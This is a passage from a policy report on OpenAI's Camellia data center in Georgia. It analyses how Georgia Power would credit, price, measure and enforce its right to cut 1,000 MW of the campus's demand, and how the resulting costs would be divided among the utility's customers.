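Judging by past practice, Georgia Power will probably count the cut in the less generous way. *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (Newsome, Hayet and colleagues, 2025), a review of the plan for the PSC staff, includes a table of the company's view of its winter needs. In that table, demand response counts toward total capacity, along with plants and purchased power. The commitment is therefore more likely to save 800 to 1,000 MW than 1,251 MW, unless Georgia Power gives the cut a rating that already allows for the reserves.

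The size of the reserve margin is disputed. Newsome and colleagues recommended using 24.5 percent for the Southern system until Georgia Power had redone its analysis. That would change the saving from Camellia's cut by only about 15 MW. The statewide effect would be much larger, at about 370 MW, which is 1.5 percent of the 24,469 MW winter peak that Georgia Power forecast for 2031.

One of the staff's reasons is that reserves partly cover the risk of a colder than normal winter, when homes need more heat. Computers don't need more power in cold weather, so a 25 percent margin may be too much for a data center. If Georgia Power held smaller reserves for the campus, it would need less capacity to serve it, and the 1 GW cut would avoid less reserve capacity.

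The staff and Georgia Power settled on 26 percent for current purchases. Under the settlement, published by the Georgia Public Service Commission, Georgia Power will collect data on how large customers use power. It will meet the staff before 30 June 2027 to discuss how to model data centers when it next studies the reserve margin.

### How Georgia Power decides what a cut is worth

The 80 percent figure is only an example. Georgia Power rates actual programs by their effective load carrying capability, which is the amount of extra demand a resource lets the grid serve without making shortages more common.

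Planners use a computer model to simulate every hour of the year many times, with different weather, forecasting errors and random plant breakdowns. When supplies run short in the simulation, customers who have agreed to interruptions are cut first, and firm customers are disconnected only if that isn't enough. Planners aim to limit those disconnections to one event in ten years. Adding Camellia's cut to the model would make them rarer, and planners could then raise demand until they were as common as before. If that took 800 MW, the cut would be worth 800 MW, even if the contract specified 1 GW.

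The unpublished limits on hours and events therefore partly determine how many plants the cut can replace. In a simulated cold spell, a cut limited to four hours could end while the grid was still short of power. This problem is growing in Georgia, where Georgia Power found that demand in recent winter storms had stayed high through the night, so the grid needed more energy over the whole storm and not just more power at dawn.

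On the other hand, pausing a training job avoids some of the winter risks the plan lists, such as plants failing in the cold, growing reliance on natural gas and uncertainty about whether other utilities will have power to sell. If Georgia Power is allowed to call for long cuts and the campus can deliver them, Camellia could get close to full credit in the model.

The plan credits Georgia Power's existing demand-side programs with 649 MW in winter.

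| Program | Winter credit |
|---|---|
| Slightly lowering the voltage on power lines | 400.6 MW |
| Prices that rise sharply when power is scarce | 126.9 MW |
| Interruptible load under the Demand Plus Energy Credit program | 92.1 MW |
| Home thermostats that the utility can adjust | 29.0 MW |
| Total | 648.6 MW |

Georgia Power lowers the voltage itself, so customers account for only 248 MW of this. Camellia's cut would be four times as large as all the other customers' cuts combined. Because it all depends on one site, a cautious planner would treat it more like a large power plant that sometimes breaks down than like small cuts spread across thousands of thermostats.

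The plan's treatment of the thermostat program makes a credit of 80 percent for Camellia look reasonable. Regulators had approved expanding the program to 50,000 devices with a target of 37 MW, and the plan credits it with 78 percent of that target in winter. Slow enrollment may account for some of the difference, so the figure isn't a precise measure of reliability.

The plan includes no credit for the OpenAI commitment because Georgia Power filed the plan early in 2025, about 18 months before announcing the agreement. The company had finished the plan's demand forecast in August 2024. The staff's testimony also came before the agreement. The next full plan is due in 2028, and Georgia Power normally studies its reserve margin the year before. Unless it publishes something sooner, those documents will be the first to show how many megawatts of credit the company gives the cut.

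### A cold spell like December 2022

Georgia Power would probably want the cut in hours like those of the December 2022 winter storm. Temperatures in Atlanta fell below 10°F, and power plants, most of them gas-fired, failed across the eastern United States. Southern Company's utilities avoided rolling blackouts, but some neighboring utilities did not. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies Tennessee and a small part of north Georgia, disconnected customers for a little over two hours on 23 December and nearly six hours on 24 December. Duke Energy also cut off customers in the Carolinas on the morning of 24 December.

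Georgia Power had no blackouts, so an extra 1,000 MW would have given it a larger margin. It might also have let the Southern system send more power to its neighbors, if the transmission lines had room. TVA was short by as much as 3,000 MW. Another 1,000 MW would have covered about a third of that shortage, so TVA would still have had blackouts, but in fewer neighborhoods.

If Georgia had been short for the same hours as TVA, Camellia would have had to cut demand for about eight hours over two days. A contract with a four-hour limit would have covered all of the first shortage and about 70 percent of the second. In practice, the cuts would have lasted longer because they would have begun before any blackouts. Operators might have wanted to keep the campus at 2,200 MW from well before dawn until late morning, and perhaps again in the evening.

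A cut of nearly six hours would use only a small part of a 100-hour annual allowance. But replacing 1,000 MW for that long would take almost 6,000 MWh, about 50% more than the four-hour event considered earlier. OpenAI would need larger batteries or have to pause more of its work.

### The 10,000 MW already approved

On 19 December 2025, seven months before Camellia became public, the PSC voted 5–0 to let Georgia Power add about 10,000 MW of capacity over roughly six years. *Georgia regulators approve 50% power capacity boost* (Amy, 2025) calls this one of the biggest such expansions in the country and reports that about 80 percent of the power is for data centers. Energy-Storage.news' *Georgia Power agrees electric bill deal with regulators* puts the total at 9,900 MW, which had been under review since July 2025.

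Regulators approved the expansion without knowing that a customer would offer to cut a gigawatt, so the offer did not make the expansion smaller. The commitment could still affect how Georgia Power uses the new capacity. Data centers account for 80 percent of that capacity, or about 8,000 MW. If none of Camellia's demand could be cut, its 4,004 MW would take up half of the data centers' share. Counting the cut as lower demand would reduce that to about a third and free about 1,250 MW for other data centers.

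This may be what Georgia Power meant in July when it promised fewer new resources "to serve future growth". The same plants would serve more customers, so the next customer would require less new construction. But people who live near the approved plants would see no difference.

The Southern Company executive estimated that the contract exceeds approved capacity by about 1 GW, but it isn't clear whether that figure already subtracts the 1 GW that Georgia Power can cut. If it does, Georgia Power will need about 1 GW more even with the cut; otherwise, the cut could close most of the gap.

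The commitment is also small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast. Georgia Power had sought bids for up to 8,500 MW for 2029 to 2031. Newsome and colleagues recommended a limit of 5,989 MW, based partly on a lower forecast of demand. The difference, about 2,500 MW, is at least twice what Camellia's cut could save. The staff had argued that the company's forecast included too much speculative construction, but dropped their opposition in a settlement ten days before the vote. Bob Sherrier, a lawyer for some of the opponents, told Amy that the demand didn't exist and might never exist.

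Georgia Power forecasts demand by running hundreds of thousands of simulations in which some proposed data centers choose another state or supplier, open late or use less power than they requested. The approved capacity was therefore meant to serve a likely amount of growth rather than particular customers. The forecast already allowed for large data centers, and Camellia could be one of them, so it is difficult to attribute any one plant to OpenAI.

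If the cut reduces construction, it will probably affect decisions that were still open in 2026. Georgia Power had planned a separate round of bidding for capacity needed in 2032 and 2033, when the campus reaches full size. The utility could order up to 1,000 MW less in that round or a later one.

Georgia Power could also retire old plants sooner. The 2025 plan proposed keeping 1,007 MW of coal, gas and oil units at Plants Scherer and Gaston open past 2028, when they had been due to close. That is almost exactly the nominal size of Camellia's cut. According to Amy, the staff expect the company to close its least efficient plants and give up some purchased power if data centers use less than forecast. It could do the same if the cut gave it spare capacity, though it has announced no such plan.

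### What kind of plant a cut can replace

Some power plants run for most of the year and others only when demand is unusually high. A combined-cycle gas plant costs more to build than a simple gas turbine, but it burns less fuel per megawatt-hour because it also makes electricity from its turbines' exhaust heat. It therefore suits customers who need power day and night, while a simple turbine suits the few hours around peak demand.

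Cutting demand at Camellia can replace equipment that Georgia Power would have run only in the hours of the cut, such as simple turbines or batteries. It would do much less to replace plants that run all year.

The 2025 plan lists three new units at Plant Yates, southwest of Atlanta, with a combined winter capacity of 1,070 MW. The commitment might save Georgia Power from building a similar group of turbines in the 2030s. By August 2026 the company had also started building two combined-cycle units at Plant Bowen, with nearly 1,500 MW between them (Swagath, 2026, *Georgia Power starts construction on new gas units at Plant Bowen*). Those two units will add more capacity than the cut could save under any of the methods above.

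### The proposed units at Plant McIntosh

Effingham County already has a large Georgia Power plant, Plant McIntosh in Rincon. Its two combined-cycle units and eight smaller gas turbines have about 2,130 MW of winter capacity. The 2025 plan proposed upgrades that would add 268 MW in stages by 2032.

Georgia Power now wants to expand the plant further, and its proposal could add two more combined-cycle units (Effingham Herald, *Friday Public Hearing to Address Data Center Power Plant Expansion*, 2026). Critics at the August hearing complained about its timing and said the application was incomplete (Landers, *Advocates scrutinize plans for Plant McIntosh expansion*, 2026).

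Landers describes the expansion as supporting local data center growth, and Camellia is by far the largest known data center project in the county, so the two are clearly connected. But the units wouldn't belong to the campus or run only for it, because Southern Company's utilities operate their plants as a single pool and use the cheapest available mix to serve all their customers. Electricity from McIntosh would go to homes and factories as well as to OpenAI, and Camellia would draw on plants throughout the system.

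Location does matter for the power lines. A plant close to a large customer can reduce how much electricity has to travel from other parts of the state and help keep local voltage steady. So Georgia Power could have good reasons to build near Camellia even though the new units would serve everyone.

The commitment is a weak reason to expect that Georgia can do without the two McIntosh units. If they were the same size as the units at Bowen, they would supply nearly 1,500 MW, and Camellia needs almost twice that much capacity even after subtracting the full 1 GW cut. The McIntosh units would also run for much of the year, while the campus would reduce its demand for perhaps a few dozen hours.

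A cut could still affect how Georgia Power runs McIntosh in an emergency. On a freezing morning, the utility might otherwise need every unit there at full output, including the small turbines. With Camellia's demand cut to 2,200 MW, the utility could keep some of them in reserve in case another plant failed.

### Could flexible data centers avoid new plants altogether?

*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), from Duke University's Nicholas Institute, makes the best-known argument that commitments like this one could reduce what utilities must build, at least for a while. It examines how much new demand could use the grid's spare capacity outside peak hours if the new customers agreed to cut back whenever that capacity ran out.

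They studied the 22 largest balancing authorities, the organizations that keep supply and demand equal in each part of the grid. For each area, they used past peaks to estimate how much demand the grid was prepared to serve. They added a constant new load to the hourly demand record and cut that load in any hour when the total would have exceeded the estimate. Then they found the largest new load that would lose no more than a chosen share of its annual energy to these cuts.

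The country could add about 76 GW of demand if that new demand were cut by 0.25 percent, and nearly 100 GW if it were cut by 0.5 percent, according to Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*. Utility Dive reported that Southern Company's area could take 8 GW at the 0.5 percent rate, the fifth-largest amount in the country. Power Magazine noted that the cuts would total about as many hours a year as those under existing American demand response programs.

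If Camellia gave up 0.5 percent of its energy, it would lose about 140,000 MWh a year, equal to 140 hours of the full 1,000 MW cut. OpenAI's offer seems close to this, but Georgia Power can cut no more than 31 percent of Camellia's supply, while the study let new customers cut as much as necessary. The difference is greatest at the peak, when existing customers already need all the power the grid was prepared to serve and a new customer would have to shut down completely.

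An invented grid that can serve 20,000 MW shows the problem. The table adds a campus that wants 3,200 MW.

| Existing customers' demand | Power left for the campus | Cut required | Shortage if the campus can cut only 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 MW | 4,000 MW | None | None |
| 17,500 MW | 2,500 MW | 700 MW | None |
| 18,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 1,200 MW | 200 MW |
| 20,000 MW | 0 | 3,200 MW | 2,200 MW |

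A campus that could shut down entirely, or run on its own batteries and generators, would need no new plants on this grid. Camellia, by contrast, would be 2,200 MW short at the peak. The Duke result therefore supports the idea that flexibility reduces the need for new capacity, but it doesn't show that Georgia could serve Camellia with its existing plants.

The 8 GW also covers Southern Company's whole area, which extends beyond Georgia. Georgia Power alone expected its winter peak to grow by 8,205 MW between early 2025 and early 2031, and few of its new customers are known to have promised cuts. As inflexible customers use the spare capacity, less remains for flexible ones.

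The method also assumes that power can flow freely within each area, although a line or substation can be full while plants elsewhere have spare capacity. A campus near Savannah could therefore need new lines, or a new plant nearby, even when Georgia as a whole has plenty of capacity. The method doesn't account for how quickly plants can start and stop, or for whether enough of them will be working on a particular cold morning.

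The researchers called their result a first-order estimate and hoped it would lead to more precise studies of each area. The later trials in Phoenix and London support the assumption that AI data centers can cut their demand for several hours, though only on a tiny scale. But Georgia Power's finding about high demand on winter nights suggests that some cuts would have to last longer than a short morning peak. Ten months after the study appeared, Georgia's commissioners approved the 10,000 MW expansion without waiting to see how much of the new demand could be flexible.

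## Who gains and who pays

Georgia Power forecasts that large new customers will save its other customers about $950 million a year from 2029. It has published no separate figure for Camellia, or for the right to cut the campus's supply by 1,000 MW. The right's value to households depends on how the PSC divides the utility's costs among customers and on the price OpenAI agreed to pay, which is secret.

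### The $950 million forecast

Georgia Power released its savings forecast when the OpenAI contract won approval. The savings total $2.847 billion over 2029–2031, and the company bases them on "projects announced to date and projected future growth", according to tEDmag. Some of the money would therefore come from customers who have not yet signed a contract. OpenAI repeated the forecast in November, just after describing the 1,000 MW commitment, Newsroom America reported. The savings come from what data centers pay for power, not from the flexibility, and a campus buys slightly less power when it cuts its demand.

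More than half of the $950 million also predates Camellia. Georgia Power promised benefits of at least $556 million a year in *Georgia PSC approves plan to deliver savings for electric customers* (2025), seven months before the public heard of the campus. That was worth $102 a year to a typical household. Matthew Kent, a Georgia Power spokesman, said the figure had risen to $180 "thanks to this contract with OpenAI", according to WGAU's *Georgia Power says OpenAI deal could save customers about $15 a month* (2026). So the contract accounts for at most $78 of the $180.

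Even that extra amount depends on other companies. In the joint statement, published by the Georgia Public Service Commission, Georgia Power agreed to the increase "to the extent this and future Large Load contracts" are enough to cover the roughly 10,000 MW of capacity approved in December 2025. The statement doesn't define "cover". If Georgia Power counts Camellia's flexible gigawatt as lower demand, the campus uses less of that capacity, and the utility would need to sign contracts with more data centers to meet the condition.

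It is also unclear whether the $950 million is a saving or a sum received. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Power approves OpenAI contract in Effingham County* calls it incremental revenue, which could mean the total before Georgia Power subtracts the cost of serving the data centers. That seems unlikely if most of them are running by 2029. About 8,000 MW of the new capacity is for data centers, which would use about 63 million MWh a year at 90 percent of full power. At that usage, $950 million is 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which might not even cover the fuel. So the figure is probably net of costs, unless Georgia Power expects only a fraction of the data centers to be open by 2029.

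Households would get only part of the money. If all of Georgia Power's 2.8 million customers were typical homes, $180 each would come to $504 million. The rest would go to businesses and to homes that use more electricity than the typical home.

The curtailment itself could save a typical household about $2.40 a month, assuming that a plant built for peak hours costs $150,000 a year per megawatt. Avoiding 1,000 MW of such plants would then save $150 million a year, and Georgia Power equates $950 million with $15 a month for a typical household. Little of the saving could arrive by 2031, because regulators have already approved the plants for those years and the campus won't reach full size until 2032.

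### What $15 of "downward pressure" means

Georgia Power has frozen its base rates, which pay for plants, lines and running costs, until the end of 2028. It will propose new rates in July 2028. In December 2025 it promised that revenue from large customers would put at least $8.50 a month of "downward pressure" on the typical household's bill from 2029 to 2031, and the joint statement raised this to $15.

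The $15 is a saving relative to what the bill would otherwise have been, AJC explains, so it need not appear as a cut or a credit. In late 2025 a typical household paid more than $175 a month, according to Fortune. If new plants and rising prices would have taken that bill to $200 in 2029, Georgia Power could keep its promise by charging $185, and the household would still pay about $10 more than before. Fuel costs, which customers pay separately from base rates, could raise the bill further.

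Those rising costs include the expansion needed to serve data centers. Georgia Power made the original $8.50 pledge in return for permission to add the 10,000 MW, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power CEO teases plans to lower rates, touts data center expansion* (2026). Some estimates put the cost of the company's grid expansion in the tens of billions of dollars. Liz Coyle of Georgia Watch said the benefits of the August agreement rested on "theoretical assumptions".

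In a more concrete part of the pledge, Georgia Power agreed to use a minimum forecast of the extra revenue from large customers when it proposes the 2028 rates. For example, if the company needed $10 billion a year from base rates and the minimum forecast were $1 billion, other customers' rates would have to raise $9 billion. If Camellia then opened late and large customers paid only $700 million, Georgia Power would normally have to absorb the $300 million shortfall until the next rate case, while households kept the lower rates.

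But the new rates would probably provide this protection only through 2031, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported, and critics call the safeguards after that "threadbare". Camellia will still be growing during those three years and won't be able to use its full 3,200 MW until 2032, after the $15 pledge has expired.

OpenAI promised in July that residents' rates would not rise "because of this project". It can pay all the costs it causes, but it doesn't set rates. A household whose bill goes up in 2029 would have no simple way to tell whether the cause was Camellia, another data center or the price of gas.

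### The minimum bill during a cut

The minimum bill is the main protection against a large customer paying too little. OpenAI owes the minimum whenever its bill at standard rates would be lower. The minimum is supposed to recover the cost of the plants and transmission lines that Georgia Power needs for the campus. According to NRDC, Southern Company told investors that the minimum bill was "designed to recover all of the costs introduced into the system".

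The PSC's 2025 orders on large customers contain no special rule for months in which Georgia Power orders a customer to use less. A brief cut in demand would barely change the bill. For example, if OpenAI's minimum were $1 billion a year, or $83 million a month, and its bill at standard rates in a busy month were $100 million, a four-hour cut of 1,000 MW would reduce its use by 4,000 MWh. At $30 per MWh, the bill would fall by $120,000, or about 0.1 percent. In a slow month with a standard bill of only $70 million, OpenAI would owe the $83 million minimum with or without the cut.

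Large customers often also pay a demand charge, based on the most power they draw at any time in the month. Curtailment wouldn't reduce this charge if the campus ran at full power on other days.

OpenAI might reasonably object to paying a minimum charge for power that Georgia Power withheld, and the contract may excuse it from doing so. That would cost other customers little, because after a hundred hours of full cuts, a reduction in proportion to the energy withheld would take only $3.6 million off a $1 billion minimum. Some utilities elsewhere also require large customers to pay for a minimum amount of energy. The NRDC letter cites two that set this amount at 60 percent, and no plausible amount of curtailment would bring Camellia's energy use near that level.

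Much more money depends on whether Georgia Power based the minimum on the campus's full 3,200 MW or on the 2,200 MW it would need at the peak. A lower minimum could comply with the rules if the flexible gigawatt requires no new power plants, but the reduction should apply only to the cost of generation, not to the cost of lines and substations.

### Payment for flexibility

Because the contract is secret, the public doesn't know whether OpenAI receives a payment or discount for accepting the cuts.

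A credit would be normal, judging by the utility's other programs:

- Georgia Power's *Curtailable Load* (2025) is open to businesses that agree to reduce demand by at least 200 kW when asked. Each signs a separate agreement with the company.
- Businesses on the rate described in Georgia Power's *Real Time Pricing* (2023), which charges them hourly prices, can choose to be interruptible under the Demand Plus Energy Credit program. As its name suggests, the program credits customers for their flexibility. The utility's 2025 plan counts on it for 92 MW, less than a tenth of what Camellia has offered.
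- Customers with their own generating equipment can let Georgia Power use it to supply the grid, in exchange for a credit on their monthly bills. Each customer's agreement sets the amount.
- A tariff that Georgia Power (2025) introduced for large customers covers cuts made with equipment at the customer's own site. Businesses already in the curtailable or interruptible programs can't join, which helps to prevent the utility from paying twice for the same reduction.

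The last of these would be the closest match if OpenAI met its commitment with batteries or generators. The programs don't show how much OpenAI would earn for cutting a gigawatt, because Georgia Power negotiates many of the terms with each customer. In another tariff for on-site equipment, Georgia Power bases part of the equipment's value to the system on the plants and energy the utility expects not to need. By the same method, OpenAI's flexibility would be worth $150 million a year in the example above if the cut replaced a full 1,000 MW.

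Other customers would still benefit if Georgia Power paid OpenAI less than the saving. With a credit of $100 million, for example, they would keep $50 million. The credit would become a subsidy only if it exceeded the saving. At $200 million, other customers would be worse off than if Georgia Power had built the plants. Testimony published by the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, one of the groups that opposed the contract, argued that flexible demand can help minimize the cost of serving large customers.

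OpenAI may also have accepted the cuts without payment. Getting 3,200 MW by 2032 is valuable in itself to a company short of computing power, and Georgia Power may have made the right to curtail one of its conditions for supplying it.

### Dividing costs by twelve monthly peaks

When the commission sets standard rates, it has to decide how much of the cost of the shared plants each group of customers should bear. Georgia uses a method called twelve coincident peaks, or 12 CP. For each month, analysts find the hour in which the whole system's demand was highest and record how much each group was using in that hour. A group's share of the costs is its total over the twelve hours divided by the system's total:

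share = (sum of the group's demand at the 12 monthly peaks) ÷ (sum of the system's demand at the 12 monthly peaks)

NRDC and its allies objected that this method spreads the cost of new plants across all customers, even if a single customer made them necessary. They warned that households could pay roughly half the cost of the generation built for Camellia, and small businesses a further share.

This could happen as follows in a hypothetical system. Existing customers draw 16,000 MW at every monthly peak, half of it in homes, and pay $2 billion a year for power plants. A new campus adds 3,200 MW of demand and requires new plants costing $1 billion a year. The campus accounts for 16.7 percent of demand (3,200 ÷ 19,200), so it pays $500 million of the $3 billion total. The other customers pay $2.5 billion, which is $500 million more than before, although they use no more power.

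Homes would bear $250 million of that increase. They would be assigned $417 million of the new plants' cost, but the campus would assume $167 million of what they used to pay for the existing plants. The groups' estimate of "roughly half" seems to count only the new plants, so it overstates the net effect on households. Their basic complaint is still sound, because a campus that pays the system's average cost can cost more to serve than it pays.

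Curtailment reduces the campus's share if it covers the monthly peak hour. Cutting 1,000 MW at all twelve monthly peaks lowers the share to 2,200 ÷ 18,200, or 12.1 percent. Cutting 1,000 MW at only two peaks lowers the campus's average demand across the twelve peaks to 3,033 MW and its share to 15.9 percent. The table shows what each side would pay, in millions of dollars a year, both if the cuts saved nothing and if they saved $150 million in plant costs.

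| Monthly peaks cut | Campus's share | Campus pays, no saving | Others pay, no saving | Campus pays, $150 million saved | Others pay, $150 million saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 500 | 2,500 | – | – |
| Two | 15.9% | 478 | 2,522 | 454 | 2,396 |
| Twelve | 12.1% | 363 | 2,637 | 345 | 2,505 |

If the campus makes two cuts and they avoid new plants, it saves $46 million and other customers save $104 million. If it makes twelve cuts and they avoid the same plants, the campus saves $155 million, but other customers pay $5 million more than if it had made no cuts, because the campus's share of the total cost falls faster than the total. If the cuts avoid no plants, other customers pay the full amount the campus saves.

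Two peaks is closer to what Georgia Power would probably need, since the grid is seldom short of power in a mild April or October. But if low demand at every monthly peak lowered OpenAI's bill, the company could predict those hours and reduce its use without being asked. Large electricity users in Texas have long done this to lower their transmission charges.

The result also depends on how Georgia counts interruptible demand that the utility never interrupts. If analysts use meter readings, only actual cuts lower the campus's share. If they count only the firm 2,200 MW, the share is 12.1 percent even in a year without cuts. They could also count the full 3,200 MW and reward the flexibility with a separate credit. Combining a credit with the lower share would pay OpenAI twice for one service. Neither the Georgia Public Service Commission's 2025 orders on large customers nor the groups' letter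 establishes which rule would apply to Camellia.

### How the minimum bill could divide the saving

A well-designed minimum bill would prevent most of these problems, because OpenAI would owe the cost of the plants built for it even if its share under 12 CP were lower. In the invented system, curtailment cuts the cost of those plants from $1 billion to $850 million a year, which brings the total to $2.85 billion. Who keeps the $150 million saved depends on the minimum bill.

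| Minimum bill | Others pay | Who keeps the $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 million, ignoring the flexibility | $1,850 million | Other customers |
| $925 million | $1,925 million | Each side keeps half |
| $850 million, with full credit for the flexibility | $2,000 million | OpenAI |

In all three cases the other customers pay no more than the $2 billion they paid before the campus arrived. So Georgia Power could truthfully promise that households won't subsidize Camellia even if OpenAI received the entire benefit of its flexibility. That would arguably be fair, since OpenAI pays for the batteries or loses the computing time. But then the 1 GW commitment wouldn't lower anyone else's bill.

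If the cut then failed to replace any plants, the lower minimum payment would cost other customers money. Georgia Power would still spend $1 billion a year on plants for the campus, while OpenAI's minimum payment would cover only $850 million. The promise about early departures wouldn't help, because OpenAI would still be a customer.

Georgia Power, like other regulated utilities, earns a profit on the money it invests in plants and lines. A customer's agreement to use less power gives it nothing comparable to invest in, so avoiding 1,000 MW of plants would reduce its future profits unless it used the spare capacity to win another large customer. The company already gains a great deal from Camellia, which brings new revenue and a reason to build. The right to curtail the campus also gives it more room for error in an emergency, whether or not it orders fewer plants.

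## Who could check or enforce the commitment

As far as the public record shows, only Georgia Power has an enforceable right to have Camellia's demand cut. OpenAI has separately promised residents that the campus will use less power before a shortage affects them, but residents would struggle to enforce that promise. Georgia's published rules for large customers don't require a cut.

### The contract, the pledge and the law

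If OpenAI refused a cut that the contract allows, Georgia Power could use whatever remedies the contract provides, or sue. A household that lost power as a result probably couldn't enforce the contract, because courts generally let outsiders do so only if the companies that signed it clearly meant to give them that right.

Georgia Power also doesn't have to use its right to cut power to the campus. Its July release describes an "ability" to reduce delivery, which leaves the decision to the utility. On a cold morning, it could let the campus run at full power and buy expensive electricity from a neighboring utility instead. OpenAI would not have broken any known term of the contract, even if other customers ended up paying for that electricity.

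OpenAI made its promise to residents in a statement on its website, and they gave nothing in return, so it probably isn't a contract. Courts sometimes enforce a promise when someone has reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss, but a resident would have to show what they did because of the promise. Political pressure is more realistic because Effingham County still has to review the detailed development plan and OpenAI wants approval for campuses elsewhere. The county will have much less leverage once the buildings are up.

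A legal duty would be stronger, because a public authority could enforce it regardless of what the two companies wanted. The Georgia Public Service Commission's April 2025 order creates no such duty. It directs the commission's staff to review a contract's financial terms and includes no check for curtailment.

Regulators addressed flexible demand when they approved the 10,000 MW expansion in December 2025. Mondaq's *Georgia Public Service Commission Approves Georgia Power's Major Generation Expansion* reports that Georgia Power agreed to work with the commission's staff to discuss flexibility, including contract terms and possible savings, with current and potential large customers. The company had 120 days to report to the commission. That condition may have encouraged Georgia Power to negotiate with OpenAI, but it doesn't require the company to obtain cuts from any customer or to use them.

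| | Contract right | OpenAI's pledge | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Cuts of up to 1,000 MW | Lower use before a shortage affects households, with no amount given | No published duty to curtail Camellia |
| Who could act on a failure | Georgia Power | Nobody directly, though the county and the public could apply pressure | The PSC, if it adopted a rule |
| Who could change it | The two companies, subject to any PSC review | OpenAI | The PSC or state lawmakers |

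The PSC regulates Georgia Power, not OpenAI, so it would have to act through the utility. For example, it could refuse to let Georgia Power charge customers for emergency power that a cut at Camellia would have made unnecessary. The April 2025 order also keeps the matter open for further orders, so a majority of the commissioners could add reporting or curtailment rules.

### Whether Georgia Power can make the cut itself

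Georgia Power hasn't explained how its own ability to reduce delivery fits together with OpenAI's promise to use less.

Georgia Power will build the substations that serve the campus, so it will almost certainly be able to disconnect some or all of the buildings. But a circuit breaker can only shut off a 530 MW building completely. It can't reduce the building's demand to 370 MW. Georgia Power depends on OpenAI's equipment and software for a gradual cut of a chosen size.

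A contract can allow disconnection as a backup if a customer doesn't reduce its demand. Georgia Power would, for example, give the campus 15 minutes to get down to 2,200 MW, then start opening breakers if the meter still showed more. OpenAI would have a strong reason to comply, because a sudden loss of power could destroy any work its computers had done since the last checkpoint, unless batteries kept them running long enough to save it.

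Georgia Power might hesitate to carry out the threat, though, because disconnecting two whole buildings could disturb the voltage on an already strained grid. Smaller circuits would make the threat more believable. If the utility could switch off 50 MW at a time, it could disconnect 20 circuits over 15 minutes and remove the full 1,000 MW gradually. Neither company has announced such an arrangement, which would be easier to include now, while the substations are unbuilt, than to add later.

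### Measuring a cut

If the contract requires a fixed reduction instead of a fixed limit, someone has to estimate the baseline, or how much power the customer would have used without the reduction. A common estimate is the customer's average use in the same hours on recent, similar days. The utility may then adjust that average to match the customer's use just before the reduction, in case that day was unusual.

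The adjustment can overstate a cut. Suppose Camellia normally draws 2,600 MW in the early morning, and Georgia Power gives notice the evening before that it wants a cut from 6 to 10 a.m. At 3 a.m. OpenAI starts a batch of low-priority jobs that raises the campus's demand to 3,200 MW, then stops them at 6 a.m. If the contract bases the baseline on those three hours, the records will show a cut of 600 MW, even though demand has only returned to its normal level.

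| | Power |
|---|---|
| Normal use from 6 to 10 a.m. | 2,600 MW |
| Use from 3 to 6 a.m., which becomes the baseline | 3,200 MW |
| Use during the event | 2,600 MW |
| Recorded cut | 600 MW |
| Actual cut | 0 |

Georgia Power would credit the campus with saving 2,400 MWh over four hours, although the campus used as much as on any other morning. This could happen without any cheating, if OpenAI only wanted to finish some extra work before the cut.

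The same method can also understate a real cut. If a campus drawing 3,200 MW starts to reduce its load early, as grid operators would want, it might average 2,900 MW in the hours that set the baseline. When it reaches 2,200 MW, the measured cut would be 700 MW instead of 1,000 MW. This would give OpenAI a reason to wait until the last moment and then cut sharply.

A fixed limit avoids both errors. With a limit of 2,200 MW, the meter would show that the campus in the table was drawing 400 MW too much. A campus already below the limit, though, complies without doing anything. A half-built Camellia, for instance, might draw only 1,600 MW in 2030. That is harmless if Georgia Power planned for 2,200 MW, but customers would get little for their money if the utility were also paying OpenAI to be available for a cut.

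Under either rule, Camellia's meter wouldn't show whether OpenAI had moved the work to another data center that Georgia Power supplies.

### Who would learn of a failure

Suppose Georgia Power orders the campus's demand cut to 2,200 MW on a freezing morning in 2033, and it stays at 2,700 MW. Georgia Power and OpenAI would know within minutes. The PSC staff could find out by asking. If the utility got the 500 MW elsewhere and nobody lost power, the public might never hear of it.

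Under the joint statement that the Georgia Public Service Commission published in August, Georgia Power promised to file a public report twice a year on how its large data center customers are performing as a group, with an update on their operations. This is in addition to an existing quarterly report on large customers. The new report could list each call for a cut and the response, but the joint statement doesn't require that. Figures for the whole group could also hide a failure at one campus.

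Because the curtailment terms are secret, the public would find it hard to judge a failure to cut demand even if it became known. If the campus stayed at 2,700 MW after Georgia Power called for a cut, OpenAI might have broken the contract, or it might have used an exemption for cuts called at short notice. The commissioners could check the clause, but the confidentiality obligations that Georgia Power cited in August might keep them from explaining their conclusion. This is a practical reason to publish the terms, as NRDC and its allies asked.

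### The audit and the Community Compact

The annual audit that OpenAI promised in July should cover curtailment, because the pledge to residents is on the list of commitments to be audited. But the audit may not cover the 1,000 MW, which isn't on the list.

The wording of the pledge could also make it easy to meet. OpenAI wrote that Camellia would be among the first data centers "designed to" reduce their electricity use in this way. An auditor could mark the commitment as met after confirming that the campus had suitable software and batteries, even if it had never cut its demand. Or the auditor could interpret the pledge as a promise to cut demand whenever households are at risk, and check whether the campus did so each time.

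To check OpenAI's compliance, the auditor would need Georgia Power's meter readings and its records of when it called for cuts. Georgia Power hasn't publicly promised to provide them. OpenAI's July statement also doesn't specify who will choose the auditor or what happens if the auditor finds a failure. Such a finding would embarrass OpenAI, but the statement sets no financial penalty.

OpenAI also plans a Georgia Community Compact to "memorialize these commitments". It said that comments from residents, officials, schools and businesses would shape the Compact, which would include specific commitments and ways to hold the company to them. If the Compact repeats the July list, it will include the pledge on power. The county could have a contract it can enforce if it also signs and both sides take on obligations, but a document signed only by OpenAI would be another public pledge.

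Neither document existed when OpenAI promised them, and it gave no publication date for either. If OpenAI counts the year from its July announcement, the first audit would be due in mid-2027. That audit could examine the campus design and the money paid to the community, but there would be no cuts in demand to examine, because power won't arrive until 2028.

### Texas's rules for large loads

Texas has a curtailment law, Senate Bill 6, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in 2025. It combines compulsory cuts with a voluntary program for large customers, Utility Dive reported. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* sets out what can happen at each stage of an emergency on the grid ERCOT operates.

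Before an expected emergency, ERCOT can call on customers of at least 75 MW that have agreed to cut their demand for payment. It buys these cuts competitively and must give at least 24 hours' notice. Customers must then stay curtailed until the emergency alert ends or their load can safely return, which could take several days.

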